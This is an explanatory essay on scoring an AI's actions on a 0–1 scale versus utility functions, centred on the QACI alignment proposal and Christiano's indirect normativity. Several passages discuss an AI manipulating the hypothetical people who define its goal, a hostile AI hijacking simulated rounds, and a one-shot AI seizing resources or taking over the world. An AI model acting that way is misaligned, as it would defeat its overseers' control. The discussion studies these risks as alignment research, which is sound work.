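# Scoring actions on a bounded scale, and whether a person can report the scores

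## What are a utility function, an action score and a bounded scale?

An action-scoring function gives a number to each action an agent could take, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. A utility function instead gives numbers to outcomes, the ways the world could turn out, so the agent has to work out which actions lead to outcomes with high numbers. Either function can serve as an AI's goal. Suppose an AI can output a single command for a Linux computer to run, and then halts. Its designers ask a person to score every command it could output between 0 and 1, with better commands scoring higher. The person needs to know what the scores mean and how much difference it makes to write 0.6 rather than 0.5.

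The question arose in this form in QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a proposal that Tamsin Leake developed in 2022 and 2023. She worked at Orthogonal, a group focused on AI alignment (the problem of building AI that does what people want). QACI would define an AI's goal with a mathematical expression based on how a past user would have answered a different question. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake describes a "one-shot AI" that returns a single action, and gives it a function that scores actions between 0 and 1 instead of a utility function. In a comment under *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, one of the developers wrote that they had recently switched QACI from scoring worlds to scoring actions.

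### Expected utility

An action, then, is one of the outputs the AI can choose between. An outcome is a way the world could turn out, including its whole later history. The AI seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so each action comes with a probability distribution over outcomes: every outcome gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A utility function U gives each outcome w a number. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

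EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all outcomes w

Here P(w | a) is the probability of outcome w given that the agent takes action a. Decision theorists disagree about whether this probability should reflect what the action is evidence for or only what it would cause. Both readings give the same result in the example below, because taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

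The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*. A walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she will be dry but encumbered whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she will be wet if it rains, and dry and unencumbered if it doesn't.

| Outcome | Probability if she takes it | Probability if she leaves it | U | U rescaled to 0–1 |
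| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free and dry | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Encumbered and dry | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should take it. With the rescaled utilities, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.4, so she should still take it.

Rescaling utilities never changes the ranking of actions by expected utility. Rescaling means multiplying every utility by the same positive number k and adding the same constant c. Because the probabilities for each action add up to 1, every action's expected utility changes from EU(a) to k × EU(a) + c, which keeps the actions in the same order. Any finite list of utilities can be put on a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest from each and dividing the result by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

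Other changes to the utilities can reverse the advice. The same entry gives the walker a second set of utilities: 8 for free and dry, 4 for encumbered and dry, and 2 for wet. The outcomes are in the same order as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second set becomes 1, one third and 0. The two rescaled sets differ only in the middle number, which is 0.5 in the first and about 0.33 in the second. The advice switches from leaving the umbrella to taking it when that number rises above 0.4.

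So knowing the order of the outcomes isn't enough. An ordinal scale shows which option is better, and a cardinal scale also shows by how much. Rescaling a cardinal scale preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Arbital's *Utility function*, written for readers interested in AI alignment, gives an example in which no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, and stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change that ratio.

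### Where the numbers come from

The standard way to find the middle number was proposed by Frank Ramsey in 1926 and taken up by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. One offers the person a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, and varies the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and the middle outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds a 75% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. For the walker, a middle value of 0.5 means that she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing a coin between staying dry without it and getting wet. A utility of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a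 50% probability of success, even though a probability can be used to measure it.

All this assumes that people evaluate lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not simply assume it. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and asked what those preferences must be like for such a utility function to exist. They gave four axioms:

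- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

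The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function U on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. U is fixed only up to rescaling, so no outcome has an absolute amount of utility, and one person's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two people may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even if one person's scale runs from torment to bliss and the other's runs between two outcomes that are almost equally dull.

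Critics have attacked the last two axioms in particular. Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. People do take such risks, though the implication sounds absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crossing the street to pick up a $10 bill. Suppose death is scored 0 and being alive with the extra $10 is scored 1. If the largest risk of death that someone would accept for the money is one in ten million, then being alive without the $10 must be scored 0.9999999. On a scale that includes a catastrophe, ordinary differences may therefore appear only in the seventh decimal place.

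In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that violates independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, as rescaling allows, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can meet both requirements, so someone with both preferences has none to report, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

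The theorem starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* notes that one can also take utility and probability as basic and let them determine what to prefer. Designers do this when they give an AI a utility function. The function guarantees that the AI's preferences are coherent, but the theorem doesn't show whether they match the preferences of the person who supplied the function.

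### Three choices that are easy to confuse

If we ask for a number between 0 and 1 for each action, we specify what gets a score and which values the score can take, but not who or what supplies the function. These three choices are independent. For example, a person could write down an unbounded utility function over outcomes, and a mathematical expression could define bounded action scores that nobody ever sees.

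Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, describe scoring functions as "similar to utility functions", but applied to actions instead of worlds or world-histories. Given probabilities, one can always turn utilities into action scores by computing expected utility. On the rescaled numbers, the walker's two actions score 0.5 and 0.4. One cannot recover the probabilities and utilities from the score alone. A score of 0.4 for leaving the umbrella could reflect a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, or the certainty of an outcome worth 0.4. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's does not need the probabilities to be given in advance, uses separate functions for the agent's beliefs (probability) and her desires (utility). An action score combines both in one number, though it need not come from such a calculation,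 since a person can simply write 0.5 beside one action and 0.4 beside another.

If the AI knows the scores and only has to pick the best action, it needs only their order. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 lead to the same choice as 0.9 and 0.1. But the AI in Leake's plan cannot compute the scoring function exactly. It has to guess, and it aims for the highest expected score, which depends on cardinal information, the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose it thinks two lists of scores are equally likely to be right. The first gives taking the umbrella 0.5 and leaving it 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are 0.4 for taking it and 0.45 for leaving it, so the AI leaves the umbrella. If the 0.5 in the first list were 0.9 instead, the order within each list would be the same, but the averages would be 0.6 and 0.45, and the AI would take the umbrella.

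So it matters what the ends of the scale mean, and the bare request does not specify this. If 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best possible outcomes, an action should score 1 only if it is certain to bring about the best outcome. If they stand for the worst and best available actions, the walker should score taking the umbrella 1 and leaving it 0. Both conventions lead to the same choice when the AI uses a single known list, but they can lead to different choices when it averages over several.

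The second choice is which values to allow. A function is bounded when all its values lie within some fixed finite interval, such as 0 to 1 or −50 to 300. Utility functions can be bounded as well as action scores. In Leake's dialogue, the utility function that the characters first have in mind also takes values between 0 and 1. With finitely many outcomes, the case the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers in the form given above, there is always a highest and a lowest utility, so one can rescale the function to fit the chosen interval. A bound is a restriction only when there are infinitely many outcomes and the utilities grow without limit. No rescaling will then fit them into a finite interval, and one has to choose a different function.

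Rescaling also differs from clamping, which replaces every value above the top of the interval with the top and every value below the bottom with the bottom. Clamping the walker's second set of utilities, 8, 4 and 2, to the interval from 0 to 1 turns all three into 1, so she no longer has any reason to prefer being dry. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the proposal, clamps the values that the AI obtains from its guesses about the user, so that a mistaken guess with an enormous value cannot dominate the decision. This safeguard works only if the values from good guesses already lie inside the interval.

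The remaining choice is who supplies the function. In a direct report, a person states the scores, or a rule that gives them, and the AI uses what the person stated. For any realistic set of actions, the person would have to state a rule, because there are too many actions to score one at a time. A command of only twenty characters, at eight bits a character, is one of about 10^48 possible strings of bits. An indirect definition defines the function as whatever a specified process, such as a person's long reflection, would return. QACI uses an indirect definition. In Leake and Persson's version, the past user is hypothetically asked a question such as "return a good scoring of actions", and the AI treats the answer as mathematics that defines the scores.

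The indirect definition still relies on a person to come up with a scoring. In the earlier sketch, the hypothetical user considers one candidate action at a time, and one way the plan could fail is that the user might not know how to return "a meaningful scalar" for it. An indirect definition can give the user more time and better tools than a questionnaire would, but it does not by itself establish what a score of 0.6 means.

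## Can a utility function be defined in advance without being written out?

Nobody knows how to write human values into a program line by line. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define it, then define the words in that definition, and so on down to operations the machine already has. Bostrom thought that coding a complete human goal this way was hopelessly out of reach. Scoring actions doesn't remove the difficulty, because a rule that ranks 10^48 possible commands has to draw on the same values and on predictions of what each command would do.

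An indirect definition gives a procedure instead of a list of scores. The encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity*, titled after Bostrom's name for the approach, gives the example of defining an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. A short description can define a very large object. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* makes this point about a person's morality by comparing it to a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with six states and two symbols that writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it halts. Nobody could write out all the ones, but the machine's description determines how many there are. If someone's morality is a short specification that she hasn't yet fully worked out, she can be wrong about what it contains. A definition based on what she would conclude after long reflection might correct mistakes that a list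 of scores she wrote today would preserve.

The definition still has to refer to something. *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists several candidates, including whatever people are talking about when they use a certain word, whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values, and what a specific virtual human would report as his value function.

### Christiano's virtual human

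The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out the virtual human in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote that, to his knowledge, the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He added that he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

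The definition starts with H, a mathematical description of one person's brain, which nobody has to write out. The definition instead refers to the model that a brute-force search would find to explain neuroimaging data. No real computer could finish the search, but the definition doesn't need it to finish. The search needs a rule for choosing among the models that fit, usually to prefer the shortest program that produces the data. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned about this rule. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. The search would then have described the universe without isolating anything about the person. He saw a similar hazard if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

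H then works with T, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. According to the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's LessWrong post presenting the idea, a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be enough for T. The person could use it to build himself a pleasant environment and then a community to work with, made of copies of himself, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. He might, however, start a program that never ends, which would hang the terminal and ruin the definition. Stopping every program after a million years would prevent most such accidents, but he eventually needs to run programs longer than any fixed limit, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that never finish.

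Accounts differ on what the person returns at the end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, describes it as whatever utility function the simulated brain comes up with after centuries of reflection. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano himself said the process probably wouldn't return a goal. Instead, it "just outputs a number", which the AI tries to control. One reader summarised U as a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a number between 0 and 1. The reply addressed a different point, so the discussion doesn't settle whether the definition includes that bound.

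### How an AI could maximise a single number

The value of a mathematical expression is already determined, so trying to maximise it makes sense only if it depends on what the AI does. The people in the hypothetical world have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate the AI, look at what it does, and return a high number if they approve. The AI knows that a faithful simulation of it will make the same choice it does. It therefore makes the number high by acting in a way they approve of, although no signal passes between its world and theirs.

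In *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano counted it as an advantage that the hypothetical people could steer the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. They could also watch it reason about them while they decided how much reward to give. One participant compared the arrangement to a trade between an AI that has power in our world but cares only about the hypothetical one, and hypothetical people who care about our world but can't affect it. Another doubted that a real number could carry enough information about human values, and thought any solution had to include observing the world.

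The same dependence gives the AI a way to cheat. If its choices affect what the hypothetical people return, it might make choices that lead them to return something easy to maximise. The commenter who raised this problem thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the process returns. A second commenter argued that the AI can't control the process if its choices don't affect it, so the initial program should take no input and the people in it should avoid running this AI, as they would any other dangerous one. Christiano partly agreed, but he said that once the people are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, because that is how they control it.

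The second commenter then said that the AI should be able to influence the number, but not the researchers who decide how to define it. A further reply treated this distinction as a safety heuristic that the researchers might drop once they understood enough theory. The plan's safety therefore depends on whether the hypothetical researchers are skilled enough to study a very capable AI without letting it manipulate them, which the definition can't guarantee.

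QACI asks the hypothetical person for a function. The AI can compare its actions by the scores the function gives them, so nobody in the hypothetical world has to simulate the AI to reward it. The person may still think about the AI while writing her answer, so the worry about influence partly remains.

### From random data to a scoring function

QACI relies on a real event. Before anyone launches the AI, the user's computer generates a large block of random data, called the "question", and displays it to her. One description uses a gigabyte of data from her webcam and other sources. The data is used only to locate her, not to teach the AI about her. A gigabyte of random data almost certainly occurs nowhere else by chance, so a mathematical search through possible worlds can use it to find this computer, and therefore this user, at this moment.

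Leake and Persson define the search using pairs of programs. The first program takes a complete state of the world and splits it into the block of data and everything else. The second puts the two back together, and can insert a different block of the same length. Simple and fast pairs get more weight, and so do pairs whose altered worlds share much of their past with the original. If a pair works in several states of the world, the definition picks those with the most weight in the relevant stretch of past or future. They intend this to select the states closest in time, so that an attacker can't capture the search by copying the data elsewhere.

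The second program also creates the counterfactual. The definition replaces the random data with the text "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the same length, and lets the laws of physics run forward from there. The user knows the plan beforehand, so when she finds readable text where she expected noise, she can tell that she is in the hypothetical case and that her answer will define the AI's goal.

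The search must also find her answer, whose content nobody knows in advance. The answer therefore carries a signature. Leake and Persson build it with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length that looks random:

signed answer = ExpensiveHash(answer text ∥ counterfactual question) ∥ answer text

The sign ∥ means that one string directly follows another. The definition picks out blocks of data, in the future of the altered world, that begin with the correct hash. Stray data on a disk would almost never pass this test, and neither would an answer to a different question. There is no secret key, so the signature doesn't prove who wrote the answer. The hash is also supposed to require a lot of computation. Leake and Persson hoped to find a formal way to check that neither the search programs nor the AI was computing the hash, but their definition doesn't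 yet include one.

The next step reads the answer text as mathematics. A function called EvalMath returns the value of the text if it is a valid expression of the required type, and otherwise returns nothing. If the required type is a natural number, "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing. QACI requires a function of this type:

(q, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ, ξ) → (A → [0;1])

The part on the right is the action-scoring function, which assigns each action in the set A a score from 0 to 1. The part on the left lists the information that the user's expression may draw on. It includes the original question (q), observations recorded before the question (μ₁) and after it (μ₂), a hypothesis about how the universe began (α), the question's place in that universe (γ), and shared information that helps locate blocks of data (ξ).

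The search usually finds several candidate answers with different weights. The definition discards any answer of the wrong type and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidates have weights of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, and the second is gibberish, the other two end up with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without this rescaling, a hypothesis about the world would count for less just because its answer was harder to find. The definition then combines the scoring functions from all the hypotheses, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI looks for an action that it expects to have a high combined score.

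The type check catches typing errors and out-of-range scores such as 1.2, but not bad judgement. A function that gives every action 0.5 passes the check and is useless.

### The user returns an expression

QACI doesn't ask the user for a table of scores. She returns an expression, and the expression may use QACI again. The inputs α, γ and ξ are there partly for this purpose, since a query to QACI needs them. Her first answer can therefore amount to "ask me again with these notes as the question, and use whatever comes back". A simple chain looks like this:

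- Round 1 returns the value of QACI("notes from round 1").
- Round 2 returns the value of QACI("notes from rounds 1 and 2").
- The last round returns an actual rule for scoring actions.

The value of the first answer is defined as the value of the last. Each round starts with the same user at the same moment of her life, with the same memories but a different text. Only the text carries information from one round to the next. A gigabyte of text holds about a billion characters, far more than she could read in one sitting, but she could search it or run programs stored in it. She has to make sure the chain of rounds ends, because an endless chain never produces a scoring function.

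She could also run rounds in parallel, asking herself a thousand slightly different versions of a question and combining the answers. Or she could define an action's score as whatever a fresh round returns when the question describes that action, so that each of the 10^48 commands would in principle get its own period of thought. Nobody would have to live through all those periods, because the AI only has to estimate the expression's value.

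The 2012 design has one person reflecting in an artificial world for as long as it takes. A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* objected that someone locked up to answer a moral question might grow resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Others feared that he would become absorbed in pleasures or put off the task forever. Christiano replied that the person could make his surroundings pleasant and give himself company. He also conceded that the person's values might change in other ways, since someone who learns he is hypothetical may revise his views about whether hypothetical people matter. A QACI user spends each round in her ordinary surroundings and then starts over, so no single round changes her much. Her ideas can still drift from one set of notes to the next, and she too knows that she is hypothetical.

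### ARC's version of 2021

Christiano returned to the problem in a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. The report was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows, including things people can't check. Part of it was about how one could build a utility function from the AI's answers.

The 2012 definition amounted to a program that would print the utility if someone ran it for an extremely long time. The 2021 definition relies on questions about real people in possible futures. A person today who can't judge how good some future would be hands the judgement to a person living a little later under the AI's protection. That person can hand it on again, and the chain ends with people who can say what they want. They may consult a simulation of hypothetical people, but the definition no longer depends on one.

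Christiano gave several reasons for the change. An AI might become powerful without being able to reason about the abstract definition of 2012. The people in that definition also lived in conditions so unlike ours that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The new questions should be easier for an AI because they combine simple predictions about people with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI needs to make. Their answers are also closer to what a realistic method for eliciting knowledge could obtain, since such a method probably couldn't obtain mathematical facts far too complex for people to derive.

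The new definition has weaknesses too. The chain may lead to people in very unlikely futures, and an AI can be good at gaining power without being able to predict those people. Someone in the chain may also realise that an earlier decision was a mistake but not report it, because an honest report would make the AI steer towards another future in which that person never exists. Christiano didn't think the strong form of the proposal could work, partly for this reason.

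### Can an AI pursue a goal that nobody can compute?

QACI sums over all possible universes and all possible search programs, and no computer could carry out those sums. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a post from April 2024, argues that an AI wouldn't need to. The formal goal only has to point to human values, which a very capable AI will model well anyway as part of its model of the world. The AI can then work out what those values are by cleverer means than running the definition.

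Mathematics has plenty of quantities that are defined without being written out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The comparison helps the defenders, because we know a lot about that number. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 integers below the limit is prime, which takes a minute to work out with a calculator.

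Other definitions give an AI no such starting point, and one commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* gave an example. The commenter replaced the neuroimaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of the data, long enough that no other data would match it, and added a brute-force search at the start to recover the original. This definition picks out the same person and the same U. We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know where the hash came from, but an AI that has only the formula can't conclude this unless it breaks the hash. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI that got stuck could borrow the models that people have of one another, or simply ask. The commenter wondered what it could ask, given that nobody knows how to formalise what "torture" means.

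So a goal can point to exactly the right thing and still be useless to the AI that has it. QACI supplies a very large amount of data, μ₁ and μ₂, to help the AI work out where it is and how the question came about. How capable an AI must be for this to be enough is an open question.

Uncomputability also makes it hard for designers to check a definition of value. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) offers another formal definition, which sums over all possible utility functions and is incomputable in theory as well as in practice. The paper acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether the definition has flaws, even though its derivation is plausible. The reply about pointers doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns an AI that already has the right goal. The designers need to know beforehand whether the goal is right, and they can't check by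 running the definition on a few easy cases.

### Whose reflection, and under what conditions?

An indirect definition doesn't spell out values, but its designers still have to make many other choices, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these choices bring values back in. For example, designers might leave hunger out of the simulated brain because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what grounds our sympathy for others. The designers must also decide how long the simulation should run, and according to the essay, probably no one has intuitions about that. QACI is less exposed to this criticism because it takes the whole person in her own room, so its designers have to choose the person but not which parts of her to model.

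That choice came up in the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*. A commenter asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the wrong values or had the right ones and reasoned badly. The post's author was 60% confident that both men and nearly everyone else would converge on almost the same values if they were rational enough, but admitted that if this is wrong, the choice of person becomes a huge problem. The commenter wasn't comfortable even with an AI that maximised the commenter's own extrapolated values. They would rather point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust than at any individual's reflection.

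*On the limits of idealized values* raises a more basic objection. We can imagine many idealized versions of ourselves, and many processes that would produce them, and each has only as much authority over our values as we decide to give it. Designers who adopt QACI make that decision for everyone the AI affects. Their choice may still be a good one, but they can't defend the result merely by saying that the user would have endorsed it.

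### Strange counterfactuals and corrupted rounds

The user actually saw random data, but the definition depends on what would have happened if she had seen something else. One critic asked Leake how she dealt with counterfactuals being under-defined. She answered that hers might be wrong but couldn't be under-defined, since the mathematics determines what they are. The search might, for example, find the block of data in an unintended place or insert the new text in an unintended way. The critic was worried that a definition could be precise but wrong in this way, and suggested that the AI should remain uncertain about which kind of counterfactual people would endorse. Leake and Persson's definition weighs many search programs against one another, but the rule for weighing them is fixed in advance.

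An accident is also more likely to disrupt a longer chain. The user might be hit by a truck before she answers, or she might drop a cup on the keyboard and send nonsense. If each of a million rounds has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37%. Leake proposed asking a thousand versions of the user, each a slightly different question, at every step and ignoring missing or garbled answers. The type check would already catch most of the nonsense. This redundancy works well against accidents that affect a few versions at random, but it helps much less with a mistake the user is disposed to make, because all thousand versions are the same person and would tend to make the same mistake.

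Another critic imagined a hostile AI that arises in some round, realises it is in a simulation, and returns its own goal. Leake conceded that it could probably take over the versions that were supposed to check one another, and she could only hope this wouldn't happen. Every round replays the same short stretch of the past, so outsiders get no extra time to build such an AI. It is more likely to come from a program that the user runs herself from the accumulated notes. A signature wouldn't stop that AI, because it could have its answer signed like any other.

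### Acting before the goal is clear

An AI with an indirect goal doesn't know at first what that goal implies. Participants in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but too complicated for it to understand yet. Until it understands its goal, it may pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power. One commenter pointed out that it might consume the universe if it needed that much computing power to work out its goal. Another thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to take over the world could probably also figure out that it should do so without destroying anything.

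Leake gave a similar answer for QACI. The AI knows that a human user will determine its goal, and it can guess early on that she would strongly dislike damage, so it has a reason to be careful. Some critics doubted that the AI would be careful enough, and one feared that it would be so careful that it did nothing. *The formal goal is a pointer* predicted, again with 60% confidence, that AIs would be less overconfident than powerful people are, but was unwilling to stake the universe on this. It suggested adapting a "Hippocratic principle", a rule against doing harm, to QACI.

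Because the AI takes one action and can think beforehand, the one-shot design reduces the danger somewhat but doesn't remove it. Leake and Persson consider letting the AI load its observations on demand, with code that fetches information from the internet whenever the AI looks something up. An AI that can send requests to the internet can affect the world before it chooses its official action.

Most of the published work on QACI dates from 2022 to 2024, and in 2026 it is still a design on paper. The 2023 definition marks its method for combining scoring functions with a question mark, and only sketches the physics on which the search would run. Formal-goal research also needs an AI that can pursue a mathematical expression as its goal. Leake wrote in 2023 that the AI systems of the time did not work this way. The language models released in 2025 and 2026 still get their behaviour from training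 on data and feedback, so there is no obvious AI system that could take a finished version of QACI as its goal.

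## Should the function score actions or outcomes?

In QACI, the user scores actions, though the proposal could have had her provide a utility function over outcomes instead. The AI has to pick an action either way, but the two designs differ in who predicts the results of each action and in how much of the user's answer is still usable when circumstances change.

### From utilities to scores, and back

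Anyone with a utility function and a set of beliefs already has an action-scoring function, since each action's expected utility can serve as its score:

s(a) = EU(a)

If U lies between 0 and 1, so does s, since an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. An AI that picks the action with the highest s does what an expected-utility maximiser with those beliefs would do. So asking for scores on actions instead of outcomes doesn't change the AI's choice, as long as the scorer can do this calculation and the beliefs and the list of actions stay fixed.

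Even someone who knows the probabilities can't work out the utilities of the outcomes from the scores of the actions. The walker in the umbrella example, who faces a 0.6 chance of rain, scored taking the umbrella 0.5 and leaving it 0.4. These scores put only two conditions on her three utilities. Being encumbered and dry must be worth 0.5, and 0.4 × U(free and dry) + 0.6 × U(wet) must equal 0.4. Many utility functions meet both conditions.

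A third action is to leave the umbrella at home and take a partly covered route, on which she gets wet three times in four when it rains. Her chance of getting wet is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and her chance of staying free and dry is 0.55.

| | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U(free and dry) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| U(encumbered and dry) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U(wet) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
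| Score: take umbrella | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score: leave umbrella | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score: covered route | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.3 |
| Best action | covered route | take umbrella | take umbrella |

The three walkers give the original two actions identical scores. With the third action available, A should take the covered route and B should still take the umbrella. Walker C likes getting wet, but you can't tell this from her first two scores.

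For any list of action scores, we can construct a utility function over outcomes that reproduces it. An outcome w includes the whole history of the world, including the action the AI took, so we can set U(w) equal to that action's score. The expected utility of each action is then its score. This function is formally correct, but it contains no information about what the person wanted the actions to achieve.

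### Leake's one-shot AI

Leake prefers action scores partly because she has in mind a one-shot AI, which halts after a single action. Such an AI never observes the action's effects or chooses again, so it doesn't need values for later situations. It only needs a way to compare its possible outputs.

Her other reason is that the AI's task is to give the best answer it can to a mathematical problem, which Leake thinks is much easier to define than behaving well in general. The scoring function is defined by a deterministic program that takes no input, so the AI cannot change which action really scores highest. The AI also doesn't have to be told that the mathematics describes the world it is in.

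The AI's indifference to the world does not make it safe. Leake writes that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its problem. It might also destroy itself by accident, because it may not understand that it is part of the world it is changing. (Researchers call the problem of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner "embedded agency".) Leake's plan therefore depends on solving two engineering problems that action scoring does not solve. The AI must be confined strongly enough that the returned action is its only predictable way of affecting anything outside, and it must prioritize getting a high score for that action over using the action to seize resources.

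Leake and Persson considered having QACI return "a proper utility function" and decided against it. They thought this "only constrains the AI's action space" and doesn't make the user's answer any easier to guess. They seem to mean that a utility function could influence a one-shot AI only through the scores it implies for outputs, so one might as well ask for the scores. They saw one possible use for utilities. If an AI with a utility function suspected that it was inside a simulation hijacked by someone hostile, it might notice that it could steer very little of the future from there, and give that possibility less weight in its decision. They weren't sure how to make this work, or whether it would help much.

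Leake expects the single Linux command being scored to build and launch a second, better AI. In her dialogue, she argues that the first AI would design this successor carefully. Because the first AI looks for the action that would maximise utility once inserted into the world, it would recognise that its successor must understand its own place in the world and keep its goals intact. But Leake makes this argument just before she replaces the utility function with action scores. After that change, the AI builds a careful successor only if careful successors score well. The person who supplies the scores therefore has to judge programs that might run for centuries, which is hard to do without a view about which futures are good.

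### Who settles the decision theory

A utility function doesn't determine a choice by itself. The AI also needs probabilities and a rule for whether to treat an action as evidence about the world or only as a cause of outcomes. Both approaches lead to the same choice for the walker, but they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory.

Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time has prepared two boxes, and a player can take either the closed box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If we treat the player's choice as evidence of what the predictor did, taking the closed box alone is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. If we count only what the choice causes, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because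 the contents of the closed box are already settled. Two AIs that want money and agree on every fact will therefore choose differently if their designers gave one the first rule and the other the second.

Christiano argued in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that designers can avoid this commitment. He defined U′(a) as how good he would judge an *action* to be after an idealized process of reflection, rather than defining U(w) as how good he would judge a world to be. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U′. In Newcomb's problem, the person reflecting decides whether taking one box or two scores higher. The AI weighs both possibilities until it can tell which way that person would decide.

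He admitted that this feels a bit like cheating, but thought the feeling was mistaken. The AI still has to do all the difficult reasoning about what follows from what. The designers only avoid committing to a definition of expected utility that they might later regret. U′ might even be the easier function to define, because actions are "close to home". Worlds are enormous, and someone who tried to evaluate whole worlds might have to think for so long that she became a very different person.

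QACI delegates less to the user than Christiano's sketch does. The designers decide in advance how the definition identifies her, and she can't settle anything until it has done so. If it identifies the wrong person, the real user's views on decision theory have no effect.

Christiano's own reservation concerned how a very capable AI would organise its thinking. Such an AI is unlikely to compute a number for each possible action in turn. It has to decide what to think about, and maximising expected utility may turn out to be a useful principle for organising that work. He didn't know whether maximising expected U′ could play the same role, and he considered this the best remaining reason to study decision theory.

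### The scorer has to forecast

Suppose the walker's AI has a better weather report, which puts the chance of rain at 0.3. With her utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.7 and taking it is still worth 0.5. An AI with those utilities would recommend leaving the umbrella, but an AI with only her scores of 0.5 for taking it and 0.4 for leaving it would recommend taking it, because her scores include her own forecast and the AI can't remove it.

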